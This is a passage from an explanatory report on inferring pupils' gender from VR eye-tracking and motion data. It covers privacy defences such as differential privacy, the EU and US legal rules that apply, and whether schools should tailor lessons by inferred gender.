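The limit holds for every classifier, including any invented later. But an $\epsilon$ of 1 allows up to 73.1% accuracy, and models already get only 65% to 70% from most unprotected gaze data, so it guarantees no reduction there. The limit drops below the virtual-classroom score of 70.8% only when $\epsilon$ is less than about 0.89. For pulse recordings, where models are right about 97% of the time, an $\epsilon$ of 1 would guarantee a substantial reduction.

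Actual accuracy can be much lower than the limit. When $\epsilon$ is large, the limit is too high to rule out a good guess, so any evidence of protection has to come from experiments.

### Repeated releases and correlated samples

If a device releases several outputs about the same person, their $\epsilon$ values add up. Suppose it protects each one-minute window of the virtual lesson with an $\epsilon$ of 0.1. An attacker who sees one window can guess correctly at most 52.5% of the time. All 13 windows together have an $\epsilon$ of 1.3, which raises that limit to 79%. After ten such lessons the total is 13, which is too high for the guarantee to offer any practical protection.

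Adding noise also protects people less when samples are correlated. Steil and colleagues calculated each feature over 30 seconds of gaze and repeated this every half second, so neighbouring values shared 29.5 seconds of data and were nearly identical. If software adds separate noise to each value, an attacker can cancel much of it by averaging many values. Averaging 100 noisy copies of the same number reduces the noise tenfold. A guarantee that treats the samples as unrelated therefore overstates how well the person is protected. The headset has to count the privacy loss over the whole recording or remove the repetition before adding noise.

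### The first tests on gaze data

Steil and colleagues say they were the first to apply differential privacy to eye tracking. They recorded ten women and ten men reading a comic, a newspaper and a textbook in a headset. They wanted to add noise to the data that would hide the reader's gender and identity but still let a program recognise the type of document.

At an $\epsilon$ of 15, gender accuracy fell almost to the chance level, which the researchers put at 54%. A model trained on noisy data still recognised the document about 55% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. In a separate test, an attacker who had earlier, noise-free recordings of the same 20 people identified only 6.4% of the noisy samples, close to the 5% expected by chance.

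The formal limit on accuracy at an $\epsilon$ of 15 is practically 100%, so it can't explain the fall in gender accuracy. The experiment shows that one type of classifier, a support vector machine, failed on these data. There was also little gender information to hide, since accuracy without noise was about 70%, or 14 of the 20 people, which is not significantly better than chance.

Bozkir, Günlü and colleagues (2020), in *Differential privacy for eye tracking with temporal correlations*, used the same recordings and tried to account for the correlations between measurements over time. They converted each series of measurements into slow and fast waves, kept only the slowest and added noise to those. This reduces both the correlations and the noise needed. In other versions, they first cut the series into short chunks or replaced each value with its difference from the one before.

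They tested $\epsilon$ values from 0.48 to 48. With the version that didn't use chunks, their best classifier recognised the document 87% of the time even at 0.48. Gender was much harder to recover. *Towards Everyday Virtual Reality through Eye Tracking* (2022) reports gender accuracies mostly between 27% and 54% for single moments. Scores well below 50% are probably a side effect of the test, which left out one person at a time. Leaving out a woman leaves nine women and ten men for training, so a model that has learned nothing useful will tend to wrongly predict "man".

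One reason to be careful with these results is that the researchers did not add together the epsilons of separate chunks. The theorem they applied allows this only if each chunk belongs to a different person. Ten minutes of reading gives about 1,200 values, or 38 chunks of 32. At 0.48 per chunk, the total epsilon for one reader would be about 18, which guarantees almost no privacy.

Second, document recognition hardly changed when $\epsilon$ rose a hundredfold. The researchers chose the number of waves to keep separately for each document type, so the classifier may have identified the type from traces left by the processing. They acknowledge that choosing this number from the data leaks some information, but consider the leak negligible.

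*Privacy-Protecting Techniques for Behavioral Biometric Data* (2021) describes a later program, Kaleido, which adds differentially private noise to gaze positions but doesn't protect their timing.

### Why a defence can fail against a stronger classifier

Most defences have no mathematical guarantee limiting what any attacker can infer, or have one that covers only part of the data. Researchers test these defences with a particular classifier instead, and a better classifier may find information that the first one missed.

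MetaGuard, an earlier defence for headset motion, illustrates this. It adds differentially private noise to body measurements such as height and arm span, but leaves hand rotation unchanged. Nair, Guo and colleagues tested it on 1,000 Beat Saber players with two existing types of model and a new neural network. One kind of attacker trained only on unprotected recordings, while the other trained on protected recordings and could learn what the defence had changed.

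| Model | No defence | MetaGuard, attacker trained on unprotected data | MetaGuard, attacker trained on protected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 90.3% | 57.4% | 79.5% |
| LightGBM | 91.0% | 67.0% | 84.3% |
| New neural network | 96.5% | 81.3% | 96.3% |

MetaGuard seems to prevent a large share of identifications when an unprepared attacker uses the random forest, but almost none when a prepared attacker uses the neural network. The network could use the rotations instead of the noisy measurements. In another test with 500 players, a single number describing how far the left hand was turned identified the player in 84% of 30-second recordings.

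A gender model could adapt in the same way, relying on other signals when a defence hides height. But Ibragimov and colleagues found that 26 of the 50 defence papers tested only unprepared attackers, and only five tested both unprepared and prepared attackers.

### Training a network to remove a trait

Instead of adding noise everywhere, researchers can train a network to change a recording so that it remains useful but no longer reveals a chosen trait. One way is to train it against a gender classifier, minimising

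$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \beta L_{\text{gender}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the useful task, such as recognising a document, and $L_{\text{gender}}$ is the gender classifier's error. The network is trained to keep the first low and the second high, while the classifier keeps learning from the altered recordings. The constant $\beta$ sets how much usefulness to give up for privacy.

Ozdel and colleagues cite a related 2021 method by Fuhl and colleagues that hid both gender and identity in gaze data. They say it outperformed differential privacy, though it has no comparable privacy guarantee.

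Most recent work has tried to hide identity instead. Nair, Guo and colleagues trained one network to tell whether two recordings came from the same level of Beat Saber and another to tell whether they came from the same player. They then trained a third to alter recordings so that the level stayed recognisable but the player seemed to be someone else. Identification rates fell to between 0.1% and 3.7% across the three identification models and both kinds of attacker.

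The altered movements looked fairly natural. In a test with 182 people, participants picked out an altered recording only slightly more often than they wrongly picked out an unaltered one. Simulated game scores changed by 0.7% on average, but the accuracy of players' cuts changed by about 6.5 centimetres. The researchers say this change may be intolerable in telemedicine or competitive gaming. They trained and tested the system only on Beat Saber, and it has no formal guarantee.

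Aziz and Komogortsev (2025), in *Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder*, took a similar approach to gaze data. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it with some loss of detail, and added noise to the compressed version. They tested the result on 105 people, using an identification model trained on the altered data.

| Version of the gaze data | People identified correctly | Average error when predicting gaze 60 milliseconds ahead |
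|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.9% | 1.82 degrees |
| Compressed and rebuilt | 34.3% | 1.17 degrees |
| With the most noise | 10.5% | 1.41 degrees |

Chance accuracy is about 1%, so some identifying information remained. One possible source is timing, such as a person's reaction speed, because the method changes only gaze positions. For this task, prediction became slightly worse during fixations but better during saccades, which lowered the average error. At the highest noise level, the recorded gaze position shifted by about one degree.

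Compression provided most of the privacy protection here, but it made little difference in Vimalkanth and Mitra's test. Reducing data to fewer numbers protects privacy only if the discarded detail is what distinguishes people.

Neither the motion study nor the autoencoder study tested whether gender could still be inferred from the protected data. Low identification rates don't show that gender is hidden. In a group of 500 women and 500 men, an attacker who knew only everyone's gender would identify just 0.2% of people correctly. The results from Nair, Guo and colleagues therefore don't establish their claim that a system that hides who people are must in practice also hide any traits that correlate with identity. An app can also show women and men different advertisements without knowing who they are.

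Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on privacy defences, and only six cover demographic traits such as gender. A convincing test of a defence that hides gender would be to train a new, strong gender classifier on altered recordings from one group of people, then try it on altered recordings from another group.

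## What does the law allow?

Suppose a school lends its sixth-graders headsets for a lesson. The supplier's software records where the pupils look, predicts whether each one is a girl or a boy, and uses the prediction to choose between two versions of the exercises.

As of December 2026, no EU-wide law specifically bans this guess, but the school would have to tell the pupils about it and justify this use of their data. In the United States, the rules depend on the state, the pupils' ages and whether the school is public or private. Most of the relevant laws there regulate how companies and schools collect and share data, and few deal directly with what anyone infers from it.

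### The EU's ban on guessing some traits

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and places detailed duties on others that it classes as high-risk. One ban concerns biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to categories based on their biometric data. Nobody may sell or use an AI system that categorises individuals this way to infer their race, politics, union membership, religion, philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not list sex, gender or age.

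The Act's original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In a joint opinion in 2021, the EU's privacy regulators recommended banning biometric categorisation by gender, ethnicity and any other ground on which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination. The legislators adopted a narrower ban.

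The ban also covers only systems that categorise individuals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a system may estimate the make-up of a group if it doesn't single anyone out. A school could therefore argue that it only wanted to know the racial mix of a class. That argument would be weak if the software labelled each pupil before adding up the labels, as most classifiers do.

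### Is gaze "biometric data"?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines biometric data as data about bodily or behavioural characteristics that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person. The AI Act omits that condition and covers any personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of such characteristics, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

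The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) list eye tracking, heartbeats, ECG and EEG as behavioural biometrics. The school's headset is therefore a biometric categorisation system under the AI Act, even if it never identifies the wearer.

The law makes an exception for categorisation that is "ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons". The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a filter that lets shoppers preview a product on their face. The headset's gender categorisation is unlikely to qualify, because the headset can show the lesson without it.

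### When is a system high-risk?

The Act's high-risk list includes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics". The Commission's draft limits this to traits the GDPR treats as sensitive. The ban already covers most of those, which leaves mainly ethnic origin, genetic data and health. One of the draft's examples of a high-risk system detects early signs of disease from the way patients walk.

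This part of the list does not cover gender. The draft describes a system, much like the school headset, that guesses customers' gender from their keystrokes to personalise advertising. The Commission classes this system as biometric categorisation but not as high-risk. The law firm Hogan Lovells found "few surprises" in this part of the draft.

The word "protected" could also cover sex and age, which are protected characteristics in discrimination law. The Commission relies on an explanatory recital in the Act that refers only to the GDPR's list. That seems the stronger argument, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission has promised a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

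In education, the high-risk list covers systems that decide admissions, assess what pupils have learned, determine the level of education they should receive or watch for cheating in tests. According to the Commission's draft, a tutoring program that adjusts the difficulty of exercises is generally not high-risk, because it supports learning without determining a pupil's future. It becomes high-risk if teachers use its reports to set final grades.

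The high-risk rules would therefore probably not apply to the headset that picks between two versions of an exercise, but they would apply if the school used the inferred gender to help decide who joined an advanced mathematics class.

### The ban on inferring emotions at school

The Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Guessing gender does not break this ban, but headset software that guesses gender could easily infer emotions too. For example, the same program might use frequent changes of gaze as a clue to both gender and boredom.

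The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) distinguish between measuring behaviour and interpreting it as emotion. A school may track students' eyes in an online exam to see whether they are looking at forbidden notes, but it may not use emotion recognition to infer how interested or attentive they are.

This distinction is hard to apply to a lesson. "Anna looked at the screen for six minutes" is a measurement, while "Anna was bored" is an inferred emotion. "Anna was not paying attention" could be either. The Commission's 2026 draft adds to the difficulty by saying that learning analytics tracking pupils' engagement are generally not high-risk. The two documents are compatible if the analytics use test answers or completed exercises, but a supplier that measures engagement from gaze would be taking a legal risk.

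Small changes to the headset's software can change its status considerably.

| What the school's software does | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Guesses gender to choose an exercise | Allowed, but the school must inform pupils |
| Guesses each pupil's race | Banned |
| Infers boredom or frustration from gaze | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Infers signs of a disease from gaze | High-risk |
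| Helps to decide a pupil's course level | High-risk |
| Watches pupils' eyes for cheating in a test | High-risk |
| Adjusts difficulty using pupils' answers | Generally not high-risk |

The duty to inform pupils comes from a separate rule for everyone who uses a biometric categorisation system, whether or not the system is high-risk. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026.

### What counts as research?

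The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The virtual-classroom study fits this exemption because nobody used its guesses to teach pupils.

A company developing a product can rely on a different exemption, which covers research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The company could train a gender model on old recordings in its laboratory without following the Act, but the Act would usually apply if it tried the model in ordinary lessons. Both exemptions concern only the AI Act, so researchers and companies still have to follow the GDPR.

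### What the 2026 Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The regulation entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

| Rules | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on biometric categorisation and emotion inference | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
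| Duty to tell people about biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as grading or inferring health from gait | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists a lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines and by then had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. A school that uses headset data to place pupils in courses therefore has another year before these duties apply. They include human oversight and, for public schools, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights.

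The amendment also changed the rules on testing for bias. The original Act gave only providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop them) specific permission to use sensitive data for this testing. The permission now also covers providers of all other AI systems and organisations that use AI. The Commission had proposed allowing such use where "necessary", but the legislators kept the stricter test of "strictly necessary".

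Anyone relying on the permission must show that other data, including artificial or anonymous data, would not work. They must also keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The new rule does not require anyone to look for bias.

The school wouldn't need this permission to check whether the headset makes more errors for girls than for boys, because gender is not sensitive data under the GDPR. It would need the permission, or another exception, to compare pupils by ethnicity or disability. An auditor could label the ethnicity of people in a lawfully acquired set of recordings, because the ban on inferring race exempts labelling such datasets. That exemption would not let the school label its pupils by race during a lesson.

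### What the GDPR requires of the school

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data:

- racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, and trade union membership
- genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely
- health, sex life and sexual orientation

Gender and age are not on the list. Gaze data are on it if a headset uses them to identify a student, but not merely because software uses them to guess gender. The guess is still personal data if the school can link it to a student, so the school needs a legal basis and a clear purpose for making it, and must use no more data than that purpose requires.

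Asking parents for permission may not be enough. In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined a school board in Skellefteå 200,000 kronor for using face recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. Their families had agreed, but the authority held that the consent was invalid because pupils depend on their school. The same reasoning about consent applies to guessing gender, even though that generally doesn't involve special-category data, as face recognition does.

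The school would also have to show that it needs to know the pupils' gender. In *Mousse* (C-394/23), decided in January 2025, the Court of Justice considered a French railway company that made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" when buying tickets online. It held that addressing customers by title was not essential to selling tickets, since the company could use a neutral greeting. A school that wants two versions of an exercise would face a similar question, because it could let each pupil choose a version.

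Accuracy is another problem, since a gaze model mislabels about three school pupils in ten. In *Deldits* (C-247/23), decided in March 2025, the Court held that people can have an incorrect gender entry in a public register corrected without proof of surgery. The headset's supplier might argue that it stored only a probability, which can be a reasonable estimate even when it points to the wrong gender. That defence is weaker if the software acts on the guess as if it were true.

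### Data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly

Data can belong to a special category even if they don't mention a sensitive trait. The leading case, C-184/20, came from Lithuania, where an anti-corruption law required some people to declare their partner's name for publication online. In August 2022, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name counted as processing special-category data, because readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it.

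The Court has since extended this approach:

- In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21), decided in July 2023, it applied the rule to records of visits to websites connected with sensitive subjects. It added that the protection does not depend on whether the information revealed is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it.
- In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), decided in October 2024, it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data. This is so even if the medicine needs no prescription and might be for somebody other than the customer.

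Gender is still not a special category under these rulings, but the gaze recording itself might be. Eye movements can show signs of illness, so one could argue that every such recording is health data, whatever the school does with it. If so, the school would need explicit consent or another of the GDPR's limited exceptions. This reading would also support Solove's argument that inference makes it nearly impossible to say which data are sensitive.

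The narrower reading is that a recording becomes health data only when someone uses it, or could reasonably be expected to use it, to learn about health. Anyone can infer something sensitive from a partner's name or a medicine order, but inferring illness from a list of gaze directions requires a suitable model. The narrower reading seems more workable, although the Court's statement that a company's aim is irrelevant counts against it.

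If the headset's guess about a pupil's gender differs from the school's records, someone might take this as a sign that the pupil is trans. This would be very poor evidence because the guesses are so often wrong, but *Meta Platforms* suggests that a wrong inference can still count as sensitive. Lawyers disagree on whether the fact that someone is trans is special-category data, although information about medical transition clearly concerns health.

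It is also unclear how the GDPR's exceptions fit with the AI Act's bans. A parent's explicit consent might, in principle, make it lawful under the GDPR to infer a child's race from biometric data, but the AI Act would still forbid it. Yet the Act states that it does not affect the GDPR, and the Future of Privacy Forum has called for official guidance on the conflict. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), another law firm.

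### Illinois and its closed list

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to get written permission before it collects a "biometric identifier". The law defines this as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one. Under a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation.

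Gaze direction is not on the list, so the law probably doesn't cover the guess in the school example. But the headset's cameras photograph the eye, and a lawyer could argue that this counts as an iris scan. The argument would be much stronger if the headset also used the iris to log students in.

In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Illinois's biometric privacy law does not cover a scan that can't identify anyone. That interpretation does not bind Illinois's own courts.

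Public schools are exempt because the law covers only private entities. The law also exempts contractors working for a "local unit of government", though it is less certain that this exemption covers a school district's supplier.

### California and inferred data

California law deals with inference more directly. The California Consumer Privacy Act covers any information that "could reasonably be linked, directly or indirectly" with a person or household (quoted in Jarin and colleagues). Its 12 categories of personal information include inferences that a company uses to build a profile of someone's characteristics, behaviour or abilities. In 2022, the state's attorney general confirmed that people can ask to see these inferences, even if the company made them itself.

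Under California's privacy law, if the headset's supplier stored "probably a girl" in a pupil's profile, the family could generally ask to see the label and have it corrected or deleted. California does not ban the guess, and gender is not on its list of "sensitive" personal information. The law applies only to businesses that are above a certain size or trade heavily in data, so it does not cover public schools. It is less clear how far the law covers a supplier that acts only on a public school's instructions.

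A separate California law on pupils' online data applies to the supplier regardless of its size. It forbids operators of school services from selling pupils' information or building profiles of them for anything other than school purposes. The supplier could therefore use the gender guess to choose an exercise for the school, but not to choose advertisements.

### State laws on neural data

Several states have recently passed laws to protect data from the nervous system. Their definitions differ in ways that matter for headsets.

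| State | In force since | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, if used for identification |
| California | January 2025 | measurements of either system, but not data inferred from non-neural information |
| Montana | October 2025 | measurements of either system, with its own rules on consent |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | measurements of the central nervous system only |

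An EEG headband in a classroom clearly measures neural activity, but Colorado's law would not cover it if the school used the data only to guess gender. Gaze is harder to classify. The more natural view is that a camera measures where the eye points, not what the nerves are doing, and on that view these laws do not cover the school's eye-tracking headset. However, eye tracking could also be seen as an indirect measurement of the peripheral nervous system, because nerves control the eye muscles.

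### Federal rules on pupils and children

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) applies to schools that receive federal education funds. If the school keeps a gender guess in a file about a pupil, the guess becomes part of the pupil's education record. Parents can then inspect it and ask the school to correct it, and the school generally needs their written consent to disclose it.

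An exception in FERPA allows schools to share records with a supplier that performs a service for them under their direct control. The law therefore regulates what happens to an inferred attribute but doesn't stop the school from inferring it. Parents can't sue under FERPA because of the Supreme Court's 2002 ruling in *Gonzaga University v. Doe*, so only the Department of Education can enforce it.

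The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to companies that run online services for children under 13, which would include most sixth-graders. These companies must get a parent's permission before collecting a child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, lets schools give permission instead if the company uses the data only for education.

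The FTC updated its children's privacy rule, COPPA, in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Personal information now includes biometric identifiers that can be used to recognise someone automatically, such as iris or gait patterns. These are only examples, unlike the items on Illinois's list, so gaze could also qualify, because models can recognise people by it. The FTC chose not to add inferred data as a separate category, because the law concerns information collected from children. But a guess at a child's gender may still be covered if it is stored with the child's name or account number.

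### Treating girls and boys differently

Discrimination law applies as well as privacy law, because the school acts on the guess. In the United States, Title IX forbids sex discrimination in education programmes that receive federal money, and its regulations allow separate classes for girls and boys only in limited circumstances. Automatically giving girls and boys different exercises could break these rules even if every guess were correct and every parent had agreed to the eye tracking.

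The EU directive against sex discrimination in goods and services excludes education, so a pupil would mostly have to rely on national law. In Britain, the Equality Act forbids schools from discriminating against pupils because of their sex. A boy who received worse exercises because the software misclassified him as a girl could also have a claim, since the Act generally covers discrimination based on a mistaken belief about someone's sex.

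## Should schools use such models?

Schools probably should not use such models to decide how to teach individual pupils. A gaze model gets the gender of about three in ten pupils wrong, and a school that needs to know a pupil's gender can usually ask. No one has shown that pupils learn more when software matches a lesson to a gender guessed from their gaze. Using such models in research on how girls and boys learn is easier to justify.

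The question is still mostly hypothetical. No school or supplier appears to have publicly reported guessing pupils' gender from their eye movements.

### The case for tailoring lessons

The virtual-classroom researchers cite studies in which girls reported less interest in programming than boys, and one in which girls needed more training time to reach the same skill level. Most research on these gaps in computing education relies on questionnaires and test results, which show little of what pupils do during a lesson. Eye tracking can record this continuously without interrupting them. The researchers argue that designers could use eye-tracking findings to adapt virtual classrooms to "the different needs of girls compared to boys", so that both develop the same skills.

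They also grant that gender is protected information and should stay hidden in the data, especially in commercial products. Yet they call gender recognition "critical" for education because it could help software personalise its support. They don't explain how a tutoring program could both hide pupils' gender and act on it.

There is some evidence that girls and boys benefit from different kinds of help. The idea goes back at least to 2000, when Arroyo, Beck and colleagues worked on adapting a tutoring program's hints in *Macroadapting AnimalWatch to Gender and Cognitive Differences*. In *Gender Differences in the Use and Benefit of Advanced Learning Technologies* (2013), Arroyo, Burleson and colleagues found that a program for learning mathematics improved both girls' and boys' learning and attitudes, but that particular features helped one or the other. These findings support the first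 half of the researchers' argument, that the differences can matter for teaching, but they don't justify guessing gender from gaze, since a program could use them without tracking anyone's eyes.

### How many pupils would get the wrong version?

Suppose a school has a "girls' version" and a "boys' version" of a lesson, and assigns them using software that infers gender with 70% accuracy. In a class of 30, nine pupils on average would get the version for the other gender, compared with 15 if the school tossed a coin for each pupil. The software would have to be about 97% accurate to get only one pupil wrong.

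If the software made a new guess every minute, as the study's model did, the average pupil would spend nearly four of the 13 minutes using the wrong version.

Even a correct guess doesn't guarantee the right lesson, because girls differ from one another and so do boys. Suppose that 60% of girls learn more from the girls' version, 60% of boys learn more from the boys' version, and everyone else learns more from the other one. With 15 girls and 15 boys, the results would be:

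| How the school chooses | Pupils who get the version that works better for them |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 15 of 30 |
| Gender guessed with 70% accuracy | about 16 of 30 |
| Pupils' actual gender | 18 of 30 |

If a share $m$ of each gender does better with "their" version, and the model is right with probability $a$ whichever version suits the pupil, then the share of pupils who get the better version is

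$$am + (1-a)(1-m)$$

Here that is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, so choosing with the model suits about one more pupil than tossing a coin. If $m$ were 90%, which would be an enormous difference between girls and boys, choosing with the model would suit about 20 pupils, while choosing by their actual gender would suit 27.

The formula may understate the model's usefulness, because the model's errors could be related to what pupils need. A girl the model mistakes for a boy may look around the room as much as most boys do, so the boys' version might suit her. But then the guess is useful only because it reflects how much she looks around, and the software could use that measurement directly.

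### Asking pupils, or responding to what they do

Asking pupils their gender on screen would be cheaper and more accurate than guessing it from their gaze. A school would need to guess mainly when a pupil has declined to answer, and guessing would then override the pupil's decision.

Schools could also let pupils choose a version. Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, consider demographic data less risky when the person affected makes the final choice or when little depends on it. But they warn that recommendations based on sex can turn slight average preferences into large ones. If software lists robot exercises first for boys, more boys will pick them because they come first, and the software will treat this as evidence that boys prefer them. Showing everyone the same options in random order would avoid the problem.

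Software can also respond to how a pupil is doing. If a pupil gets two questions about loops wrong, it can offer another example, whatever their gender. In *Gender and Cognitive Differences in Help Effectiveness During Problem Solving*, Woolf, Arroyo and colleagues studied two tutoring programs and found that pupils learned more once the hints matched their basic cognitive skills. For example, pupils with low cognitive development learned more when they worked with concrete objects on the screen. Girls spent more time with the hints than boys, but a program that adapts to skill would give the same help to a boy who needed it.

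Gaze data could still be useful to a school. A headset might detect that a pupil never looked at a slide and show the slide again. It could do this without guessing the pupil's gender, and without guessing whether the pupil was bored, which EU law generally forbids in schools.

### From head movements to "more guidance"

In the virtual classroom, frequent head movement made the model more likely to predict "boy". The researchers interpret this as boys exploring the room more, which they think probably reflects a greater interest in computational thinking. They conclude that "girls require more guidance when exploring the VR classroom" and that lessons should explicitly promote girls' interest and confidence.

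The headsets measured how often pupils moved their heads, but not why, and restlessness could explain the result as well as interest could. The researchers also report that girls seemed to pay more attention to the teacher and the screen, which presented the lesson. Someone else could conclude from the same results that boys need more guidance, because they spent more time looking at their classmates.

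It would help to know who learned more. The pupils took tests before and after the lesson, but the paper doesn't compare the results with the gaze features. The researchers also didn't test a tailored lesson. A suitable experiment would give extra guidance to randomly chosen girls and boys, then compare how much everyone learned. Tailoring by gender would make sense only if the guidance clearly helped one gender more. Even then, a pupil's own answers might be a better basis for deciding who gets the guidance.

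Without such evidence, a rule that girls need more guidance could easily become a stereotype. A girl who is ahead of the class might get simpler explanations than she needs, while a boy who is lost might get too little help. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024) points out that teaching materials can harm learning if they overestimate or underestimate a pupil's ability. It also cites research showing that teachers' biased assumptions about ability damage pupils' performance.

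That paper tested language models in the role of teacher, using more than 17,000 explanations and 27 protected attributes. All the leading models of the time showed similar biases, which were largest for income and disability and smallest for sex or gender and for race or ethnicity. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) reports that feedback from language models can still differ in tone and style depending on gender cues, even when the requests mean the same thing. A supplier that passed a gaze-based guess to a language-model tutor would be adding a gender cue that would often be wrong.

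### Gaze models as research tools

The virtual-classroom researchers could reply that these objections apply to a product they haven't built. They describe their work as a proof of concept, and research on group differences can be useful even if many guesses about individuals are wrong. A model that predicts new pupils' gender better than chance is evidence that girls and boys differ somewhere in the 43 features, possibly in a combination that comparing averages would miss.

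This seems a reasonable use, although a classifier is not always the best tool for it. Baker and colleagues recommend statistical models designed to describe groups for questions about groups. Such a model could estimate how much longer girls looked at the teacher, give a margin of error, and test whether the difference remained among pupils with the same programming experience.

Findings about groups can also improve a lesson for everyone. If the virtual classmates distract boys more than girls on average, a designer can make them less distracting in every headset. The software doesn't need to infer anyone's gender, and girls who were distracted benefit too.

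### The debate over demographic predictors

Education researchers have had a similar argument about early-warning systems, which predict who will fail a course or drop out so that schools can decide which students to help. In *Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions*, Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues cite a review that found gender was the most common demographic feature in studies predicting student success between 2007 and 2018. ("EDM" stands for educational data mining.) Baker and colleagues report that the American company PowerSchool included demographic data in its predictions, while its competitors BrightBytes and Infinite Campus did not.

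One argument for including such data is that it can make predictions more accurate. If two students have the same grades and attendance but one faces discrimination, their outcomes may differ in a way that only the demographic data can predict. In a 2021 study, Yu and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy but still favoured including the data, arguing that leaving out race can amount to a "colorblind" ideology that ignores inequality and helps to preserve it.

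Baker and colleagues consider the evidence on accuracy mixed. They accept that a model without race could make a student's disadvantages look like personal failings. But they think a model that lists race as a reason a student is at risk could do similar damage, because a teacher might blame the student's culture and overlook what the school is doing wrong. Which danger is greater probably depends on what the teacher sees on the screen and how the school explains it.

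They conclude that schools should use demographic data to check models for fairness and generally not to make the predictions. They have several reasons:

- A school can act on absences or late homework but can't change a student's race. A prediction that relies on race may also stay high after the school's help has started to work.
- The outcomes may themselves be biased. In one study, adding race improved predictions of course grades for students with identical assignment marks and participation. Baker and colleagues think the model had learned the instructors' biased grading.
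- A wealthy white boy who is failing his classes may get a reassuring prediction because students like him usually graduate, and so miss out on help.
- The categories are crude. In Seattle, nearly 40% of students recorded as Black or African-American speak a language other than English at home, so the category covers people with very different backgrounds.

These objections apply to gender guessed from gaze as well, with the added problem that the guess is often wrong.

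Baker and colleagues also distinguish mediating variables from proxies. Poverty may cause absences, for example, and absences raise the risk of dropping out for rich and poor students alike. Absence is then a mediating variable, and a school can try to reduce it. If only poor families get food aid, a record of receiving it would be a proxy, because it predicts dropping out only by revealing that the family is poor.

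The same test would be useful for gaze and head movement. If looking at the screen for longer helps both girls and boys learn, a school can reasonably act on it. If head movement predicts test scores only because boys move more and happen to score differently, using it amounts to using gender. The virtual-classroom study doesn't establish which is true of its features.

### Do demographic data improve predictions?

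Cohausz and colleagues tested this on four public datasets. The table gives results for XGBoost models from a later, extended version of the analysis. The baseline always predicts the average or the most common result. The first two rows show typical errors, so lower is better, and the last two show F1 scores, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Baseline | Demographic data only | Study data only | Both |
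|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,411 engineering students in Colombia (error) | 23.11 | 20.43 | 14.39 | 14.28 |
| 1,044 records from Portuguese secondary schools (error) | 3.86 | 3.83 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| 480 pupils, mostly from Kuwait and Jordan (F1) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 22,437 records from online courses in Britain (F1) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Demographic data made almost no difference once a model had study data, meaning earlier grades, activity such as time spent on a learning platform, or both. Cohausz and colleagues suggest that poverty or discrimination has usually affected a student's grades and study time, so the study data already reflect most of the effect. Demographic data tend to matter more at the start of a course, when a school knows little else about its students.

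The models still used demographic data when they had them. In the Portuguese dataset, these features accounted for 26% of the total importance even though they didn't reduce the error. For the British courses, the researchers removed the demographic features from a simpler, linear model without retraining it, which changed the prediction for about a third of the students. Individual students can therefore get different predictions because of their demographics, with no gain in accuracy overall.

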